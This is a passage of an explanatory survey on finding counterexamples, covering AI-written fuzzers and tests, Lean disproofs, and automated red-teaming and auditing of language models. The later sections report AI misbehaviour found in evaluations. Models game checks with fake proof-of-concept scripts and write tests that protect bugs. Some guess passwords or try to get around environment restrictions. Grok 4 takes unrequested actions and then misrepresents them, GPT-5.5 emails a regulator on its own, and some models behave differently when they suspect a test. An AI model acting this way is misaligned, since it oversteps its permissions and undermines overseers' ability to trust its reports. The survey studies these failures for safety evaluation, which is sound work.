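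A model can also write the part of a fuzzer that builds the inputs. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram (2026) had coding agents write these input generators for seven Java libraries. On four of them, the agents' generators reached significantly more code than human-written ones. Coverage guidance significantly improved all the human-written generators but not the agents', perhaps because the agents had already built what they learned from the code into their generators. Reaching a line of code doesn't always expose a bug in it, so higher coverage is only indirect evidence that agents' generators find more bugs.

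Using a model to write a generator is also cheap, because the model is needed only once and the generator can then produce any number of inputs. Loose (2026) reports in *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* that a harness, the code that passes a fuzzer's inputs to a library, took an average of $3.20 and ten minutes to write. Twelve hours of fuzzing with these harnesses found three bugs in projects that were already part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. But according to *SAFuzz* (2026), automatically generated harnesses often cause false crashes because they get the rules for valid inputs wrong. H is false in those cases, so the crashes aren't counterexamples.

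### Tests that protect a bug

Most tests that models write are unit tests, which check a program's output for a few chosen inputs. They can be useful. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by models detected 20 of 29 past bugs in Python projects, while the existing human-written tests detected five. The comparison favors the models, though, because bugs that survive in a project have usually got past its existing tests.

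A model that works out a test's expected output from the code may copy a bug in the code into the test. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, give an example from a Java library. A function should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, even when Java stores them as different types. The faulty version reported that "abc" stored as one type was different from "abc" stored as another. A model shown this version wrote a test requiring the two to be different.

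Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for each faulty change and revised them until they passed. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while 2.4% to 4.8% caught the fault. Revising tests until they pass contributes to this result, but many test-writing tools work that way. After several later changes to the projects, between 83% and 91% of the tests that protected a fault still did. A developer who fixes such a fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

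A property can hide a bug in the same way if a model derives it from the code. Naziri and colleagues traced 78% of their agent's properties to documentation and 14% to code. For programs that serve language models, 38% came from code, so the risk was probably greatest there.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model first describe what the function is meant to do, then write tests from the description alone. Adding the description while leaving the faulty code in the prompt helped much less. But without the code, the model would also lack clues for writing a good generator. An overseer could have one model choose properties from the documentation and another read the code to write the generator, though none of these studies tested that arrangement.

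### False reports

A property can also be wrong because the program's developers never promised it. The Python library requests contains a class called LookupDict, which is built on Python's ordinary dictionary. The agent that Maaz and colleagues built reported that LookupDict doesn't behave like a dictionary, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to. The agent also reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. This was one of the five reports that the researchers passed on to developers, and the maintainers replied that the behavior was intended and came from the difference between calendars.

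The agent already had instructions to test only properties explicitly claimed for the code, so such instructions aren't enough. Running the failing input doesn't settle such cases either, because everyone agrees on what the program returned. A bug report should therefore quote the sentence in the documentation that the result contradicts. If there is no such sentence, the reporter should ask the maintainers what they intended.

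False bug reports take much less effort to produce than to check. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, tried several ways to stop people from sending worthless security reports written with AI. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried bans, which people can avoid by opening new accounts, and public shaming, which helped a little. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports because it was getting too many bad ones. These reports came from people chasing rewards, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of a careful testing agent, but maintainers have to read reports from both.

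*AnyPoC* (2026) argues that human checking now limits how many bugs models can usefully find, and proposes that every report include a script that demonstrates the bug. This would filter out many reports based on a misreading of the code. *AnyPoC* also warns of reward hacking, in which a model meets this requirement without showing a real bug. For example, a script could print a fake error message without ever calling the program it is supposed to test. The maintainer, or a checker acting for them, should run the script on an untouched copy of the program and confirm that the failure comes from the program.

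## Refuting statements in a proof assistant

A script can confirm a bug by running the program on the failing input. This doesn't work for many mathematical counterexamples, such as a function on all the real numbers or an infinite family of point sets. A proof assistant can still check them, because it checks a proof about the counterexample and doesn't have to compute every value.

AI groups mostly use the proof assistant Lean. To disprove "for every x, P(x)" in Lean, one writes the opposite statement, "there is an x for which P(x) is false", names a particular x\*, and proves that P(x\*) is false. This is a complete disproof of the claim that Euler's formula always gives a prime:

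```lean
example : ∃ n : ℕ, ¬ Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) :=
  ⟨40, by norm_num⟩
```

Here ∃ means "there is", ℕ is the set of whole numbers from 0 up, and ¬ means "not", so the first line states that n² + n + 41 is not prime for some n. The second line supplies 40 and calls norm_num, an arithmetic routine, which calculates that the expression equals 1681 and proves that 1681 isn't prime. If someone changes 40 to 39, Lean rejects the file, because 1601 is prime.

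When the claim has conditions, the disproof must also show that the counterexample meets them. *Learning to Disprove* writes such a target as "there is an x with H(x) and not P(x)". For the textbook counterexample 12, 6 and 8, Lean would require proofs that 12 divides 6 × 8 = 48 and that it divides neither 6 nor 8.

Negating a claim also turns any "there is" inside it into "for every". One form of the unit distance conjecture is that Erdős's bound holds for all large n with some constant C, so a disproof has to show that no C works. A Lean version of the disproof, listed on the Lean package index Reservoir, starts from an arbitrary C and chooses the number system to suit it. Three AI systems, directed from a single Claude Code session, wrote the Lean version in one working day in June 2026.

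Lean also accepts disproofs that name no counterexample, such as one that assumes P(x) holds for every x and derives a contradiction. The refutation is just as certain, but the overseer has no specific case to look at, which makes it harder to notice when the formal claim doesn't match the intended one.

### What Lean checks

An overseer can rely on Lean's check without following the reasoning, once a few loopholes are closed. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, and a file can contain added assumptions or an unnoticed change to the statement. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against this with SafeVerify, which compares the finished file with the original statement and rejects added assumptions and placeholders such as "sorry". SiliconANGLE reported that the Lean files for OpenAI's ten August results contained no "sorry".

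Lean cannot check that the formal statement is the one somebody meant. Suppose a model has to translate "n − 1 is always less than n" and chooses whole numbers from 0 up. Lean then accepts this disproof:

```lean
example : ∃ n : ℕ, ¬ (n - 1 < n) :=
  ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
```

The natural numbers don't include −1, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0, and 0 is not less than 0. The disproof is correct, but it refutes only the translation. The translator should have added the condition n > 0 or used the integers, and either change makes the statement true.

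### Automatic search and language models

Proof assistants had tools for finding counterexamples long before language models could use them. Quickcheck in Isabelle and Plausible in Lean apply property-based testing to mathematical statements, and Quickcheck can also work through small cases systematically. Both tools can easily find a counterexample to Euler's formula, which fails for 14 of the numbers from 0 to 99. A hundred random draws from that range would miss all 14 with a probability of about three in ten million.

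Nitpick, also in Isabelle, looks for a small finite structure in which the claim is false. It turns the search into a satisfiability problem and passes it to a solver. For example, the claim might be that xy = yx for any operation that is associative, meaning (xy)z = x(yz), and has an element e such that multiplying by e changes nothing. This is true when there are only one or two elements, but it can be false with three. In one counterexample, the elements are e, a and b, and any product of a's and b's equals its first factor, so ab = a and ba = b. Once e is fixed, there are only 3⁴ = 81 possible multiplication tables for three elements.

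A one-to-one function from a finite set to itself must reach every element of the set. The claim that this holds for all sets is false, but a search through finite sets can never refute it. The function that sends n to n + 1 refutes it, because it is one-to-one on the whole numbers from 0 up but never reaches 0. Random testing can't establish that the function is one-to-one, since that is a property of infinitely many pairs. A language model can propose the function and then prove in Lean that n + 1 = m + 1 implies n = m, and that n + 1 is never 0.

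| Tool | How it searches | Suits | Struggles with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickcheck, Plausible | generates cases and evaluates the claim on each | numbers, lists and other data, with properties a computer can evaluate | rare failures, infinite objects, "there is" over an infinite range |
| Nitpick | looks for a small finite world with a solver | algebra, relations and logic with small counterexamples | claims whose counterexamples are all large or infinite |
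| Language model with Lean | proposes a candidate, then writes a proof about it | functions, infinite structures and families of examples | candidates it doesn't think of, and proofs it can't complete |

The automatic tools take almost no time to run, so it makes sense to try them first. A language model can need far longer. In the experiments by Moalla and colleagues, one accepted attempt took 95 hours of active work, and one proof was 7,124 lines long.

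### Searching for a proof and a disproof together

AI provers need millions of practice statements, far more than people have written in Lean, so developers have models translate problems from ordinary language. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) began with 869,659 problems from the web and kept 712,073 translations after filtering. At least 20% of these translations were still wrong, which would be more than 140,000 statements. A prover that looks only for proofs uses its whole search budget on each false statement.

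Xin and colleagues therefore ran two searches on every statement, one for a proof and one for a proof of its negation, and stopped both as soon as either succeeded. They trained the next version of the model on both the proofs and the disproofs, so even a bad translation could be useful.

A rough calculation shows when the second search pays for itself. Suppose a share f of the statements are false, the right search needs m attempts on average, and the prover gives up after k. Looking only for proofs costs (1 − f)m + fk attempts per statement, while running both searches costs 2m. The double search is cheaper when

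k/m > (1 + f)/f.

With f = 0.2 the threshold is 6, so the second search saves effort if the prover would otherwise persist for more than six times as long as a typical success takes. With only one statement in a hundred false, the threshold is 101. The second search is therefore much more valuable for raw machine translations than for statements that experts have already checked. (The calculation leaves out statements that neither search can settle, on which the second search doubles the cost.)

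Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, also trained by proving or disproving translated problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that there were about 80 million of them.

Other systems use the negation more selectively. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) tries to disprove only the statements it has failed to prove. *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) describes a system for problems that ask for a value, such as the largest number with some property. The system proposes an answer, then tries both to prove it right and to prove it wrong. If it proves the answer wrong, it adds that answer to a list of failures and proposes another.

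Moalla and colleagues' h1, released in October 2026, leaves more of the strategy to the model. A general-purpose language model edits a Lean file and revises it in response to errors until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out. On problem sets that allow it, the checker accepts either a proof or a disproof. With a small open-weight model and a budget of under $0.30 per problem, h1 solved 50 of 100 formalised research problems with known solutions, matching AlphaProof's published score.

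### Finding bad translations

Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 open problems from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research conjectures written in Lean. h1 settled eight. It also produced short disproofs of several entries, which revealed that those entries did not express the intended conjecture. One was an entry for the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the conditions that force a shape to be a sphere. The entry lacked a hypothesis, so it covered cases that the conjecture does not. The maintainers have since fixed most of the faulty entries.

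A short disproof of a famous conjecture is a reason to suspect the translation, but it doesn't prove that the translation is wrong. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, for example, fits on one line and is genuine. A better test is to check the counterexample from the Lean file against the conjecture as originally written. If the disproof of "n − 1 < n" uses n = 0, the overseer can ask whether the author meant to include 0 and whether ordinary subtraction gives the same result. The answer usually reveals the missing condition. Adding that condition isn't monster-barring if the original text already contained it. The overseer should then run the search again, because the repaired statement may have other faults.

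A translation error can also produce a statement whose conditions contradict each other. Such a statement has no counterexample, because no case meets its conditions, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. In an example from Xin and colleagues, the conditions include z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1 for every complex number z, but taking z = 1 gives 1 = −1. The statement concludes that θ = 5π/3 whenever tan θ = 2√3, although tan(5π/3) is −√3. To catch such statements, the researchers kept the conditions, replaced the conclusion with "False", and asked the model to prove it. If it succeeded, they discarded the statement.

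Neither test catches a translation that is true but differs from the original. Suppose a model translates "there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime" as "there is a prime p for which p + 2 is also prime". The conditions are consistent and the statement is easy to prove (p = 3), but the proof makes no progress on the original statement, the twin prime conjecture. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found systematic differences between the formal statements and the originals in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems that researchers use for testing.

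So someone who understands the subject has to read the formal statement. Johan Commelin, who directs an initiative that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, made this point about OpenAI's October release in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. OpenAI had counted about 42% of the 722 papers as formally verified. A handful of the Lean statements had technical problems, which were easy to fix. Commelin added that some others appeared to prove less than the papers claimed, though he had not confirmed this himself.

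The definitions need reading too. If Lean's library lacks a concept, the model has to write its own definition, and a mistake there changes the meaning of every statement that uses it.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not follow the proof in its paper. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any problem an algorithm can solve. Such a mismatch would mean that Lean has not verified the paper's argument, but it would not undermine the theorem, provided that the Lean statement expresses it faithfully. So an overseer who only wants to know whether a conjecture is false can skip the written argument and check the Lean statement and its definitions.

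### Disputes over what a disproof refutes

The disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, one of OpenAI's August results, led to a dispute in which both sides had Lean code. A counterexample to the conjecture is a pair of different groups that both meet its two technical conditions but produce the same algebra.

In September, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the abstract of a paper on the online philosophy archive PhilArchive that called the disproof invalid. The abstract reported two independent failures, found by tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean. The paper's own Lean code formalised both failures and compiled without errors or "sorry". The abstract concluded that the conjecture remained open.

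Two Lean files cannot prove contradictory statements unless one of them adds an assumption or Lean itself has a fault. If neither is the case, the paper's code can't show that OpenAI's formal theorem is false. It could only support an argument that the theorem differs in meaning from Connes's conjecture, and compiling more code doesn't settle whether it does.

The dispute matters much less because there are other counterexamples, at least one of which predates it. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, constructed a different pair of groups with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a draft of the proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou also describes OpenAI's construction as a counterexample, and explains that its two groups differ because only one of them contains an element that first returns to the starting point after four repetitions. A paper on Anthropic's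 website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives a third pair. All three constructions would have to fail for the conjecture to remain open. Zhou used Lean only for selected parts of the argument, so Zhou's counterexample doesn't depend on OpenAI's formal statement or on a complete Lean proof.

A headline could easily confuse two very different results about the Poincaré conjecture. In October, h1 refuted only a faulty entry in a collection. In December, OpenAI published a disproof of a real open problem, the smooth four-dimensional version, which says that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be matched continuously with a sphere can also be matched with it smoothly. Morrison (2026) notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that OpenAI gave two proofs, using different tools, and that only one had a Lean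 version. One proof is enough to refute the conjecture. Morrison, who helped develop the tools behind the other proof, has started a public project to formalise it.

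## Searching for inputs on which another model misbehaves

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a system misbehave, in order to refute a claim of the form "on every input of this kind, the model does not do X". For example, a developer who doubts the claim "this chatbot never insults its users" has to send the chatbot messages and look at the replies, because nobody can write that claim as a statement in Lean.

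As before, H means that the input is of the right kind, and P means that the response is not an instance of X. A short program can check for some behaviours, such as giving out a social security number, but checking for others requires judgment. A large search also produces more transcripts than people can read, so the checker is usually itself a model, and its mistakes limit how well the method works.

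The UK AI Security Institute ran into false alarms when it tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checker model flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage. People then read a sample of the flagged transcripts and found no sabotage in any of them. In most, the tested model had done something less than ideal but had given a reasonable justification.

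### One model questions another

Automated red-teaming of this kind goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had one language model write questions, sent each one to a chatbot, and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. The classifier was a smaller model trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

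The first version needed almost no human effort. The researchers gave the question-writing model the start of a numbered list, "List of questions to ask someone", and let it continue. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the half a million distinct questions, or 3.7%. Only about 2% of the questions were themselves offensive, so the chatbot often failed on questions that an innocent user might ask.

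The researchers then used these failures to find more. Putting a few of them in the prompt as examples raised the failure rate without much loss of variety. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the question-writing model for drawing offensive replies, raised the rate above 40%. But the model did this largely by exploiting one weakness repeatedly, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

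To limit this, the training minimised a combined loss:

loss = α × (drift from the original question-writer) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss).

The first term keeps the model close to its starting point, where its questions were varied. The second falls as the questions draw more offensive replies. Setting α to 0.3 produced the "invisible" questions, while 0.4 produced questions about as varied as a set written by paid human testers and about as likely to draw an offensive reply. A developer can also encourage variety directly by penalizing questions that resemble earlier ones.

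People and models tended to find different failures. Offensive questions made up 36% of those written by human testers, compared with at most 19% for any automated method. A developer who relied only on the human questions would have learned less about how the chatbot treats polite users.

### The procedure

A search of this kind has five steps:

1. Define the behaviour. A written definition of X should settle borderline cases, or the checker will settle them in its own way.
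2. Choose the space of inputs, including who is supposed to be writing, which tools the model has, and what its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contains. This fixes H.
3. Generate candidate inputs.
4. Run the model on them and have the checker score the responses.
5. Confirm the hits and vary them. A person reads the transcript, then someone reruns the input and changes its details to see what the failure depends on.

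The last step resembles shrinking in property-based testing, except that the tester also wants to know how far the failure spreads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives an example. During training, reviewers noticed tasks that showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, then rewarded it for guessing common passwords. Anthropic built new tests from environments without this flaw. Every production Claude model tried to obtain credentials in every run, and in about 20% of runs Mythos 5.1 made more serious attempts to get around the restrictions of its environment. The behaviour had therefore spread well beyond the tasks where the model learned it. Anthropic checked the rest of its computer-use training and temporarily removed about half of the environments from future runs because they rewarded such behaviour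 or made it easy.

### Human testers and auditing agents

Human testers can notice failures that nobody thought to define, but their time is expensive. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks by human testers on models of three sizes. Among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types of model showed no such trend. A small team of testers may therefore find fewer failures as models improve, even when failures remain.

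Auditing agents are refuters that hold a whole conversation and adapt to the replies, so they automate more of a tester's job. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 because models now have far more possible behaviours than people can test by hand. Each audit starts from a seed, a short description of a scenario. An auditor model writes the system prompt, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools that the target (the model under test) tries to use. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the checker, scores the transcript.

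In the tests for Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every target, and three models scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts. Grok 4 sometimes took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when asked. A single-question test would have missed the misrepresentation, which appears only when somebody follows up.

By September 2026 the audits had grown. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenarios, and a session could contain dozens of conversations. The auditor could also give the target real tools on an isolated computer. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, partly because it more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Anthropic lists seven blind spots, including very long sessions, work alongside other AI agents, and languages other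 than English.

| Who writes the inputs | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | notice failures nobody had defined | slow and expensive |
| A model writing single questions | cheap and varied | misses failures that take several turns |
| A model trained by reinforcement learning | high failure rate | may repeat one trick |
| An auditing agent | adapts to replies and can simulate tools | invents details that may look fake |

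One way to find out how many failures these audits miss is to plant some. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. However, the test included only three saboteurs, and none of them had learned to hide what it was doing.

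### Checking the checker

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool to Petri that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. A model processes the definition of the behaviour, generates scenarios, runs them with the target model, and scores the results from 1 to 10. To test the scoring, the researchers rated 40 transcripts by hand and compared their ratings with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in exactly the same order as the researchers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second with 0.75.

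These figures probably overstate how well the two models score transcripts, because the researchers had refined the scoring prompt by studying those models' mistakes. A rank correlation can also hide a consistent error. Bloom counts a transcript as a hit if it scores at least 7, so a checker that scores everything two points too high could produce many false hits and still have a correlation of 1. Opus and the researchers agreed best on the lowest and highest scores, which is reassuring given this risk.

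A checker may be more accurate when it scores fewer qualities at once. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, labelled 65 Petri transcripts by hand for signs that the target suspected it was being tested. A checker that scored one quality at a time matched these labels better than Petri's usual checker, which scores every quality together.

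A checker may also be too lenient when the target comes from the same model family. Anthropic had models grade transcripts of bad behaviour, telling them in some cases that Claude had written the transcript and in others that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told the author was Claude. The effect is tiny, and the checker in that audit was the older Mythos 5, but it's a reason to test any model for this bias before using it as a checker.

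Human reviewers usually read only flagged transcripts, so they can find false alarms but not failures that the checker missed. Perez and colleagues considered missed failures the worse problem and suggested lowering the threshold for a flag, even though this causes more false alarms. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the checker did not flag.

### From one counterexample to a rate

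If n = 40 refutes a claim about Euler's formula, it does so every time anyone checks. A language model, however, picks its words partly at random, so it may misbehave on a prompt once and then behave well on the same prompt nine times. One genuine failure still refutes "the model never does X", but a developer often already knows that the model sometimes does X and wants to know how often.

Suppose the model misbehaves on input x with probability p(x), and x makes up a share w(x) of real use. The rate of misbehaviour in use is then

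the sum of w(x) × p(x) over all inputs x.

An auditor looks for inputs on which the model is likely to misbehave (high p(x)) and pays little attention to how often those inputs occur (w(x)). An input that makes the model misbehave half the time but turns up in one conversation in a million adds only one failure per two million conversations. For this reason, Anthropic uses its audit scores mainly to compare models. The absolute numbers depend on which scenarios people chose to write.

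Bloom reports an elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of behaviour and model, or 19,200 conversations in all. When they ran individual scenarios five times each, those that almost always or almost never drew out the behaviour gave stable scores. Scores for the scenarios in between varied a lot from run to run, so a single run is weak evidence of how such a scenario usually scores.

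The elicitation rate also depends on the auditing model. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to become more and more peppy during a conversation, then tested whether Bloom could distinguish it from a normal one. The two models' average scores differed by about one point when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points when other models did. A low elicitation rate may therefore mean that the auditing model was poor at drawing the behaviour out.

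Misbehavior rates are also harder to interpret when the auditor can rewind a conversation and try another branch. If the target misbehaves in 5% of branches, independently, the chance that it misbehaves in at least one of ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Both figures are correct, but reporting only the second would make the model look eight times worse. Souly and colleagues avoid this by reporting separate results for any branch, the last branch and the average over branches.

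### Inputs that could really occur

A bizarre prompt counts as a counterexample if the claim covers hostile users, because a hostile user could type it. But if the claim covers only ordinary office work, an implausible story about an office doesn't count, however badly the model behaves.

The most direct way to get realistic inputs is to take them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Since the conversations are a random sample, the failure rate in these replies can also be used to forecast how often the new model will fail after release.

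The researchers compared replaying ordinary conversations with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the usual tests. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved a form of reward hacking. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the live system, such as how tools behave. Ordinary conversations also rarely contain the extreme situations that adversarial tests are meant to cover, so developers need both kinds of test.

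No real conversations exist for a situation that hasn't happened yet, such as a model finding evidence of fraud by its own developer, so auditors have to invent them. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that reads each of the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite if the message is implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds, adding specific names and places and making the opportunities to misbehave less obvious. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47%. But some targets then didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave. Their transcripts get good scores but aren't evidence that they would have behaved well if they had noticed it.

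Ahlqvist and colleagues also used the target to make the test more convincing. The auditor drafts a message, a second copy of the target explains what looks fake about it, and the auditor revises it. The copy then chooses the more realistic of the two versions. To measure the result, they showed the target an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the target couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

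| Target | Audit judged more realistic: standard Petri | With revision | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

Even the revised audits are a long way from 50%. The last column shows that greater realism can lower or raise a model's score, depending on which unrealistic features were causing its behaviour. Under standard Petri, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter, and nobody to turn to. The more realistic audits never put it in that position. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, went along with harmful requests more often when they came up gradually during routine work.

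The revisions also make an audit much more expensive. When the researchers spent a similar amount on longer audits without revisions, the worst branches showed more concerning behaviour but were less realistic. The researchers recommend the longer audits for finding as many failures as possible, and the revised audits for cases where a model might be behaving well only because it recognises a test.

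### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a faulty sorting program, a language model might behave better when it is being tested. If it does, a failed search for counterexamples is weak evidence of how it behaves in use. Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 in 17.1%.

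Souly and colleagues distinguish two ways a model may recognise a test. It may detect a flaw in the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously invented results, or the task itself may look suspicious. To deal with the first, they built a close imitation of Claude Code's prompts and tools. On ordinary programming tasks, the best of the models they tested could then tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, because the stakes were unusually high. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if real deployments contain the same tasks, since they would look just as suspicious there. That argument fails for situations that are far more common in tests than in real use.

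An overseer who counts how often a model mentions that it may be in a test still doesn't know whether that suspicion changed its behaviour. Anthropic tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by damping the internal activity that represents being in a test and running the audits again. According to the system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated modestly more often with misuse and harmful system prompts, while other results changed little. Anthropic concluded that the model might be somewhat more likely to assist with misuse in deployment than its tests suggested. Damping can have side effects, so the model's failure to recognise the test may not explain the whole change.

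The experiment gives a rough correction for the scores, but it doesn't stop models from noticing tests. Developers have tried to address that by making the test environment more realistic. Petri's third version, which Anthropic has handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, has an add-on called Dish that runs the target inside the software it uses in deployment. Meridian Labs explains that the target then sees its real system prompt and tool definitions, so the auditor has less to invent. In tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues on coding scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 judged 21% of audits with Dish more realistic than a real conversation, compared with 9% without it. For the four other models, the share stayed at 3% or less.

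A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that what models represent internally about being tested differs from what they write. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had been modest so far.

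Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In one scenario, the model talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it, and it kept steering the user towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". In other transcripts, the translations suggested that the model thought it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. Suspecting a test therefore doesn't always make a model behave better, so an overseer can't correct for that suspicion by assuming it does.

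## What debate theory asks of the side that refutes

An overseer can't always tell whether a proposed counterexample is valid. One model may report that a program fails on some input, and another may reply that the output is correct, for reasons the overseer can't follow. Debate is a scalable oversight method for such cases. Two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge who knows less than either. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly.

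A critic is a refuter that argues before a judge that another model's answer is wrong. In the debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues, two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, but both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues leave for experiments to settle.

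The first example in "AI Safety via Debate" is about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or temperatures, because each speaker has to answer the other's last point. A debate stays short because it follows one line through the possible arguments, but the result is informative only if both debaters choose their points well.

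### Games over "for every" and "there is"

Suppose the claim is that for every x there is a y such that R(x, y). The critic picks x, the defender picks y, and the judge checks whether R(x, y) holds for that one pair. If the claim is true, a perfect defender can answer every x. If it is false, a perfect critic picks an x for which no y works. For example, if the claim is that three colours are enough for every map, the critic offers a map, the defender colours it, and the judge only has to look for two neighbours of the same colour.

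Each additional "for every" or "there is" adds a move to the debate. If the number of moves can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

A computer that works out who wins a game by trying every line of play needs little memory. The search can take exponentially long, but the computer only has to remember the line it is on and can reuse that memory for the next. Conversely, a debate can check a very long computation that uses little memory. The defender states what the memory holds at the halfway point, and the critic picks the half that contains an error. Repeating this n times narrows 2ⁿ steps down to one, which the judge checks.

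Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting primes. Suppose a defender claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six:

| Claim in dispute | Defender's breakdown | True counts | Critic picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 primes in 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 3 primes in 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 2 primes in 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
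| 1 prime in 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | neither is prime | 15 |

The judge checks the additions and sees that 15 is 3 × 5. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the critic would need only a hundred choices. But to choose correctly, the critic has to know which half of the range the defender has miscounted, which requires counting the primes in it. The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so this difficulty doesn't arise there.

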